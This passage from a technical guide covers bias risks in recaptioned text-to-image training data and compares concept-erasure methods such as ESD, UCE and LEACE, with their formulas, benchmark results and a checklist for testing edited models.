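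Hirota and colleagues measured only gender bias, but guesses about age could do more harm. A captioner that calls young adults "girls" would recreate the confusion between age words and adult pictures that recaptioning was supposed to fix. If a captioner avoids sexual language and describes a pornographic picture only as "a woman on a bed", the image generator may learn to associate nudity with the word "woman". Nobody seems to have measured either effect, but the second risk is a good reason to filter explicit pictures before recaptioning the rest.

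#### One convention for everything

Alt text from many sites varies in what it leaves out, but when one captioning model describes every image, anything it can't describe is missing or wrong throughout the dataset. Betker and colleagues found that their captioner was unreliable about the relative positions of objects, and that DALL-E 3 had trouble with phrases such as "to the left of" as a result.

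Repetitive wording can also hurt performance. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that generated captions for videos improved search but made video classification less accurate. The researchers suspected that the cause was repeated phrases, which they found in about 3 percent of the captions. They had a small language model rewrite each caption in under thirty words, which removed the repetition, but a rewriter that can't check the video may introduce errors.

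#### Lost names and local knowledge

In examples from Li and colleagues, recaptioning replaced the alt text "Western Kingbird" with a description of a small grey and yellow bird, and "Moyie BC railway" with a description of a yellow train beside water that didn't mention the place in British Columbia. These captions are accurate, but a model can't learn from them what a western kingbird looks like. This may be one reason CLIP did so badly on ImageNet after training only on new captions, since many of ImageNet's labels are names of species and dog breeds.

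A captioner can also supply the wrong name. Betker and colleagues found that their captioner often invented a species for botanical drawings, even when the correct name was written on the picture. DALL-E 3 was then unreliable when users asked for particular species.

Local terms are especially easy to lose. In *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) generated a picture of a "mediterranean nuragic shrine", had a model describe it, and generated a second picture from the description. "Nuragic" refers to the Bronze Age culture of Sardinia. The description mentioned a round stone temple, spiral carvings and bull horns, but not the culture. They did this with 150 pictures and found large visual differences between the first and second pictures in nearly every case. They didn't compare these with the differences between two pictures generated from the same prompt, so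 the overall result is weak evidence of how much the descriptions lost.

#### Attempts to fix these errors

*RICO* (2025) describes checking a caption by generating a picture from it, comparing that picture with the original, and correcting the caption where the two differ. This should catch a missing table or an invented man. It is less likely to catch a guess about gender, because an image generator with the same stereotype could produce a matching picture even if the caption didn't mention gender.

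*BioPro* (2025) sets out a more precise goal for gender. A captioner should use neutral words when a person's gender is unclear and keep the gender word when it is evident. This would reduce guessing but wouldn't necessarily remove marking. If a captioner finds gender "evident" more often for women than for men, captions without a gender word will still disproportionately describe men.

Nucleus AI uses more accurate captioners for diagrams, scientific figures and pictures containing text, where captioners are more likely to invent details. A developer could do the same for pictures of people, or for groups that the first captioner often describes wrongly.

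### Long captions, short prompts and prompt rewriting

A model trained on 50-word descriptions has had little training on short prompts such as "a doctor". *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) tested recent generators as a source of training pictures for image classifiers. Qwen, FLUX-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced much more useful pictures from detailed captions than from bare category names, and the pictures were also more varied and realistic.

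Developers can reduce the mismatch by including short captions in training. Stone and colleagues randomly selected between one and ten sentences from each long caption, which raised search accuracy with MS-COCO's short captions from 51.9 to 56.3 percent without reducing accuracy on long descriptions. Which sentences are kept can also affect marking. If a woman's gender usually appears in the opening sentence and a man's appears later, shortening the captions will remove mentions of women's and men's gender at different rates.

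Alternatively, a language model can lengthen the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand prompts to between 15 and 80 words. They tested DALL-E 3 on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, and used another model to judge whether each image was correct. With the expanded prompts, the share of correct images rose from 70.4 to 81.0 percent. The gain was only 3.4 percentage points for DALL-E 2 and 4.2 for Stable Diffusion XL. One would expect this if training on long captions made DALL-E 3 depend more on long prompts, although the three models also differ in other ways.

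The rewriter has to invent whatever the user left out. In an example that OpenAI gave GPT-4 to imitate, "a man holding a sword" became "a pale figure with long white hair" in a dark forest. In another, the rewrite added an elderly raccoon as the opponent of a frog playing dominoes. Rewriting can also add a skin colour, an age or a style of dress to a request that mentioned none, as when OpenAI's system put traditional Saudi clothes into a prompt about a couple cooking at home.

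Rewriting prompts can also reduce a bias. If a rewriter chooses a doctor's gender at random, an image generator that draws mostly men could produce an even split, provided it follows the longer prompt. But the association between doctors and men would remain in the generator and reappear without the rewriter. Testers should save the rewritten prompts and, where possible, test the generator both with and without rewriting.

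### Checklist for a recaptioned dataset

- Find out which captioner the developers used, what data it learned from and the exact instructions it received. A captioner trained on LAION may have learned the associations that the new captions are supposed to remove.
- Check whether it received the alt text. If it did, count how often site-specific words survived. If it didn't, count how many names of people, places and species disappeared.
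- Find out what share of the original captions remains in training, both overall and for each word of concern.
- For each of those words, compare how often the unwanted feature appears in its pictures before and after recaptioning. Also count how often the word itself appears, because it may only have become rarer.
- Compare how often captions mention gender, age and ethnicity for each group. Unequal rates mean that marking remains.
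- Have people compare a few hundred captions per group with the pictures, and record wrong or unsupported guesses separately from invented objects.
- Look for explicit pictures with captions that don't mention the sexual content, and remove those pictures.
- Check that captions vary in length and wording, and that some are as short as the prompts people type.
- Ask for a comparison between models trained on the same pictures with old and new captions. It should include short neutral prompts, prompts that name the alternative, and a count of features that nobody requested.
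- If the finished product rewrites prompts, ask for results without the rewriter as well.

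## Concept erasure: separating concepts in a model already trained

Filtering, rebalancing and recaptioning only help if the developer then trains a model on the changed data. Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually has neither its training data nor the computing power to retrain it. Retraining is expensive even for the original developer, and it may not solve the problem. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The researchers gave that model 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the results, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

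Concept erasure changes a trained model, or its embeddings, so that it no longer produces or encodes a chosen concept. Some of these edits take less than a minute. Erasure requires access to the model's weights or embeddings, so customers of a closed image generator can't do it.

### Deleting a concept and cutting a link

A developer might want to delete nudity altogether from an image generator meant for schools. A link between "nurse" and women is a different problem, because the model needs to keep both concepts.

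Suppose a model represents "woman" and "nurse" by two embeddings, u and v, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. To delete "woman", the developer removes the direction u from every embedding. "Woman" shrinks to nothing, and "nurse" becomes

v − 0.6u, with length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

The erasure has unintentionally shortened the embedding of "nurse" by a fifth. If the cosine were 0.9, only 0.44 of the length would remain. Rescaling the embedding to length 1 doesn't restore it, because its direction has also changed.

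To cut the link, the developer subtracts 0.6u from "nurse" alone and leaves "woman" unchanged. The cosine between them falls to 0, and the model keeps both concepts. This is harder in a real model, where every word passes through the same layers, so a change to "nurse" will also affect similar words, such as "midwife", by an amount the developer may not want.

### Fine-tuning away from a concept

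Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced, uses guidance in reverse. It trains a copy of the model to move away from the unwanted concept, instead of towards it, whenever the prompt names it. The copy's new target is

ε(x, c) ← ε₀(x) − η[ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)]

Here x is a partly denoised image, c is the concept's name, and ε₀ is the noise that the frozen original model predicts with or without that name. The number η sets the strength of the edit. The copy generates its own training images from the concept's name, so the method needs no dataset. Training took 1,000 steps.

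The formula comes from the goal of making an image less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

This goal already implies some damage to other concepts. If the original model rates a picture of a donkey as somewhat horse-like, erasing "horse" will make that picture less likely too.

The result also depends on which layers the developer trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. Using it to erase Van Gogh's style had little effect on other artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers instead, and it removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from many other artists' pictures. The researchers recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

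That recommendation also applies to sexual content that a model has linked to age words or nationalities, because the user's prompt never names that content. For age words, the developer should delete the sexual content instead of just cutting the link, because a model that keeps both concepts may still combine them.

### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new weights directly, without any training. Their method, UCE, edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One helps determine which parts of the picture a word affects, and the other determines what the word contributes there. For each matrix, the developer lists a set E of concepts to edit and a set P to preserve. The new matrix W minimises

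Σ over E of ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ over P of ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

where W₀ is the old matrix, cᵢ and cⱼ are text embeddings, and vᵢ is the new output that the developer wants for cᵢ. The solution is

W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The choice of vᵢ determines whether the edit deletes a concept or cuts a link. To delete an artist's style, the developer sets vᵢ to the old output for a general word such as "art". To change the gender balance of "doctor", the developer keeps the word and adjusts it along the directions for "male" and "female":

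vᵢ = W₀(cᵢ + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂)

The embeddings a₁ and a₂ represent the two attributes. In the "nurse" example, the attribute would be "woman", with α = −0.6. In practice, the method finds α by generating pictures, using CLIP to count men and women, adjusting α and repeating. Once an occupation is within 5 percentage points of the target, the method moves it to the preserved set so that later edits don't disturb it.

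Gandikota and colleagues tested this on 35 occupations with a target of half men and half women. They measured the gap between the actual and desired shares, divided by the desired share. The average gap fell from 0.67 to 0.22, equivalent to a change from an 83.5/16.5 split to 61/39. For librarians it fell from 0.86 to 0.07. However, CLIP labelled gender both during the adjustment and in the final test, so a mistake CLIP makes consistently would not show up in the results.

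Balancing gender for an occupation also doesn't balance it for every phrase that describes people. Half the pictures for "person" showed men, compared with 88 percent for "successful person". The researchers warn that correcting one attribute at a time can leave biases in another. Men appeared in 48 percent of the pictures for "a black person" and 96 percent of those for "a native american person".

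UCE can make many edits at once, up to a limit. In a test with 1,000 artists, the researchers erased some from the model and preserved the rest. Erasing 100 had little effect on general image quality, but erasing 500 cut the score for how well pictures matched their prompts from 31.3 to 21.1.

The method also depends on the model's design. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as suitable for any model with linear cross-attention matrices. FLUX processes text and image together in joint attention layers, so a developer can't assume that an edit designed for Stable Diffusion will work on it.

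### Erasing a concept from embeddings

A developer who uses embeddings for search or classification can edit them without changing the model. *LEACE* (2023) sets out a way to stop any linear classifier from detecting a concept such as gender. A linear classifier adds up the numbers in an embedding, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The paper proves that no such classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average embedding is the same for every group. The method therefore only has to remove the differences between the averages:

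r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an embedding and μ is the average of all embeddings. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, a step called whitening, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P picks out the directions correlated with the concept after whitening. Among edits of this general kind that meet the condition, this one changes the embeddings least on average. Removing the direction between two group averages, as in the "nurse" example, can change them more than necessary.

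The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into embeddings, using a classifier that predicted each person's profession. Erasing gender from the embeddings lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and it reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. Developers who train new classifiers on erased embeddings should therefore measure bias again after training. LEACE's guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which may still detect gender.

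#### When the concept is correlated with something useful

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that LEACE has a further problem when the erased concept is correlated with one that the developer wants to keep. In the earlier rebalancing example of 10,000 people, nurses made up 16 percent of the women and 4 percent of the men. A linear score that gives every nurse 1 and everyone else 0 would average 0.16 for women and 0.04 for men. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal, so it rules out this score.

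If the score still separates nurses from other people by one point, equalising the averages requires lowering women's scores by 0.12 relative to men in the same job. Male nurses would then rank above female nurses in a search, and the score would reveal gender within each job. Avoiding this requires either making the score worse at recognising nurses or treating the jobs differently for men and women. The same conflict affects any method that equalises the averages across the whole dataset.

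He and colleagues propose a version called TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages separately within each job:

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P_C Σ^(+½)(x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the embeddings, and its two powers undo and apply whitening. P_C picks out the directions correlated with gender among nurses or among everyone else. Male and female nurses then have the same average score, and the score can still be used to recognise nurses. An embedding that looks like a nurse's is still more likely to be a woman's, because most nurses in the data are women.

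The researchers tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using four image models, including CLIP. Information about the erased attribute remained within groups in all four models. On hospital chest X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost. The researchers took CLIP's image embeddings before the step that makes them comparable with text, so the results don't show how either method would affect a search for "nurse".

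### Debiasing CLIP's text and images together

Editing only CLIP's text embeddings or only its image embeddings can stop the two from matching. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) also found that the two sets of embeddings have different biases. In embedding association tests, the image embeddings had a significant link between men and careers, while the biases in the text embeddings mainly concerned race and the link between gender and science.

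Their method adds a small network that estimates the biased part of each embedding and subtracts it:

new embedding = f(x) − B(f(x))

Here f is CLIP, which stays unchanged, and B is the added network, which is used for both text and images. One training goal is to make the part removed from a text similar to the part removed from its matching image. The other uses pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer". It aims to give both prompts the same embedding once the bias is removed, while keeping them matched to the right pictures.

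The table shows results for gender in two versions of CLIP. A MaxSkew of 0 means evenly balanced search results. Biased-prompts edits only the text embeddings, while CLIP-clip deletes the same positions from both the text and image embeddings.

| Method | MaxSkew, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy (%), ViT-B/16 | MaxSkew, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet accuracy (%), ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 68.3 | 0.138 | 63.4 |
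| Biased-prompts | 0.161 | 65.1 | 0.094 | 60.4 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 68.0 | 0.107 | 59.6 |
| Joint method | 0.080 | 68.1 | 0.090 | 62.5 |

The joint method reduced the imbalance most and kept nearly all of CLIP's accuracy. The improvement was much smaller on FACET, a set of full-body photographs that Zhang and colleagues had not used in training. There, MaxSkew for the ViT-B/16 model fell from 0.478 to 0.446. Developers should therefore test a debiased model on pictures like those it will handle in use.

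Aligning the two sides mattered more for race than for gender. MaxSkew for race fell from 0.528 to 0.353 with the full method, but only to 0.492 without the alignment goal.

The method may weaken searches that deliberately mention gender, because its training makes "male dancer" and "female dancer" more alike. ImageNet accuracy would not reveal this, since ImageNet's labels are mostly objects and animals.

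| Method | Can it delete a concept? | Can it cut a link and keep both concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Yes | No |
| UCE | Yes | Yes, for words on the developer's list |
| LEACE | Yes, for linear classifiers | No |
| TC-LEACE | Only within each group, such as a job | Partly: it keeps the job but removes gender within it |
| Joint CLIP debiasing | It aims to remove the attribute | Partly: it keeps the job but may lose the attribute |

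### Why overlap sets a limit

Wang and colleagues prove that deleting an entangled concept must change other concepts too. They represent each concept as a region of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while drawing. Let κ be the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts. Then

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and γ is the limit on the average change to other concepts' activations. L is how quickly a concept's chance of appearing can change as the activations change. If there is any overlap, ε and γ can't both be zero. The proof assumes that small changes in the activations have limited effects on the picture. The researchers checked this assumption for ordinary variations in prompts.

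They then applied 13 erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, deleting "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" in turn. For each target, they generated about 200 pictures from each of four kinds of prompt and used CLIP to identify what the pictures showed. The table gives averages for five of the methods. The last two columns show how well the models still drew related and unrelated concepts, on a scale where the original model scores 100.

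| Method | Pictures without the target when the prompt names it (%) | Related concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the 13 methods scored both above 90 on removal and above 80 on related concepts. For STEREO, which aims for especially thorough removal, the damage to related concepts increased with the estimated overlap (κ). The score for related concepts was 32.0 after deleting "castle" (κ = 0.27) and 1.8 after deleting "dog" (κ = 0.89).

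The choice of method mattered more than the choice of concept, though, and STEREO did a lot of damage even for "castle". The estimate of κ is also more useful for ranking concepts than as an exact value, since for "castle" it rose to 0.77 when measured at an earlier denoising step. Evidence for newer models is limited. In FLUX, ESD lowered scores for related concepts to 36–41, while scores for unrelated concepts stayed above 95.

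### Benchmarks of damage and incomplete removal

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench from more than 100 concepts related in four ways: lookalike objects, artists with similar styles, broader and narrower categories, and pairs such as "sun and moon". They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated 10 pictures for each prompt, with over 10 prompts per concept. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept in the test of lookalike objects, averaged over 10 erased concepts.

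| Method | Erased concept, such as "cat" (%) | Paraphrases, such as "kitten" (%) | Similar concepts, such as "tiger" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

UCE did the least damage, but it also left more of the erased concept than any other method. The other four methods reduced recognition of similar concepts by about 20 percentage points. Erasure damaged artists' styles more. After Receler erased one artist, CLIP recognised similar artists' styles in 22.8 percent of pictures, down from 69.0 percent.

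These scores don't capture every kind of damage. Eleven people compared pictures made before and after UCE edits, showing concepts the edits weren't meant to erase. They generally preferred the originals and found fewer distortions in them, so a picture may be worse even if CLIP still recognises it as a tiger.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on longer descriptions. The study combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "small red wooden car", and generated four pictures per prompt. Measured with CLIP, erased objects still appeared 23 to 34 percent of the time, down from 93 percent. But objects the models were supposed to keep appeared only 53 to 67 percent of the time, down from 92 percent.

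Erasing a broad category had little effect on the narrower concepts within it. After each method had erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle more than 90 percent of the time. Erasing a broad identity or content label may likewise leave the unwanted association in its narrower terms.

Erasure also moved attributes to the wrong objects. When a prompt included an erased object with some attribute next to an ordinary object, the attribute appeared on the ordinary object in 52 to 61 percent of cases, up from 35 percent before erasure. For example, given the prompt "a blue couch and a potted plant", a model with "couch" erased might generate a blue plant. An auditor who didn't know about the edit could easily mistake this for an ordinary binding failure.

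The choice of test concepts can make a method look harmless or destructive. In UCE's object test, accuracy on other objects was 79.8 percent, slightly above the original model's 78.2 percent. But those objects included churches, golf balls and parachutes, which have little in common. UCE lost 2.3 percentage points on the similar objects in EraseBench and about 25 points on the prompts that Saha and colleagues used. Both benchmarks tested deletion, so they don't show how much damage separating two linked concepts would do.

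### Protecting neighbouring concepts

Many methods try to limit the damage by adding a second goal. *SELECT* (2025) gives the general form:

minimise D(new model on target, old model on replacement) + λ D(new model on others, old model on others)

D measures the difference in behaviour, and λ sets how much weight preserving other concepts gets. UCE's set P serves the same purpose as the second term. The difficulty is choosing which concepts to include. *SELECT* uses concepts closely related to the target to mark where the erasure should stop.

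An edit can also apply only to the part of the image where the target concept appears. This protects the background, but *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't determine which meanings should survive within the edited area. Its method therefore combines local editing with explicit protection for similar concepts.

Methods designed to limit damage to other concepts, such as TRUST and CPE, can offer a better compromise. In tests by Wang and colleagues, both removed much more of the target than ESD did, though scores on related concepts fell by 4 to 9 points. But protecting concepts can also undo the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals to the protected set one at a time, results for those animals improved, but cats gradually reappeared.

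Grouping related targets may help. Amara and colleagues found fewer distortions in similar concepts after erasing a concept together with its paraphrases (quality score 78.3) than after erasing the concept alone (71.9). Saha and colleagues removed objects more completely by erasing their variants one after another than all at once.

### Tests an erased model should pass

Erased concepts can sometimes be recovered, so a model that passes these tests may still contain the concept. Testers should also run each test on the original model, with the same prompts and random starting points.

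- **The target by name.** The concept should not appear for its name, paraphrases, narrower terms or descriptions with added details. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) also lists changes of style and context among the conditions that recent evaluations cover.
- **The target without its name.** Prompts that mention only things usually found with the concept should not bring it back. If the erased concept is sexual content, these prompts should describe adults only.
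- **Close neighbours.** The model should still draw the concepts most similar to the target. General scores can miss this damage, so *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) includes a separate measure of whether, for example, "camera" survives the erasure of "gun". Testers should report the worst result as well as the average.
- **Unrelated concepts.** These should look the same as before, and people should check some of the pictures for distortions.
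- **Both sides of a cut link.** If the aim was to separate "nurse" from women, the model should still draw "a woman", "a nurse", "a female nurse" and "a male nurse" correctly. The share of women for "a nurse" should be close to the target.
- **Other attributes.** Balancing gender should not make the people in the pictures whiter, younger or more sexualised.
- **Two objects in one prompt.** Colours and other attributes should stay on the right objects.
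- **An independent judge.** The classifier that measures success should not be the one that guided the edit, and people should check a sample of its labels.
- **New data, for embeddings.** On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier fails by design, so that result shows nothing about other data. Testers should try linear and nonlinear classifiers on new examples, both overall and within each job or other group that matters.
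- **The finished model.** Testers should repeat everything after the last edit, because a later edit can undo or distort an earlier one.
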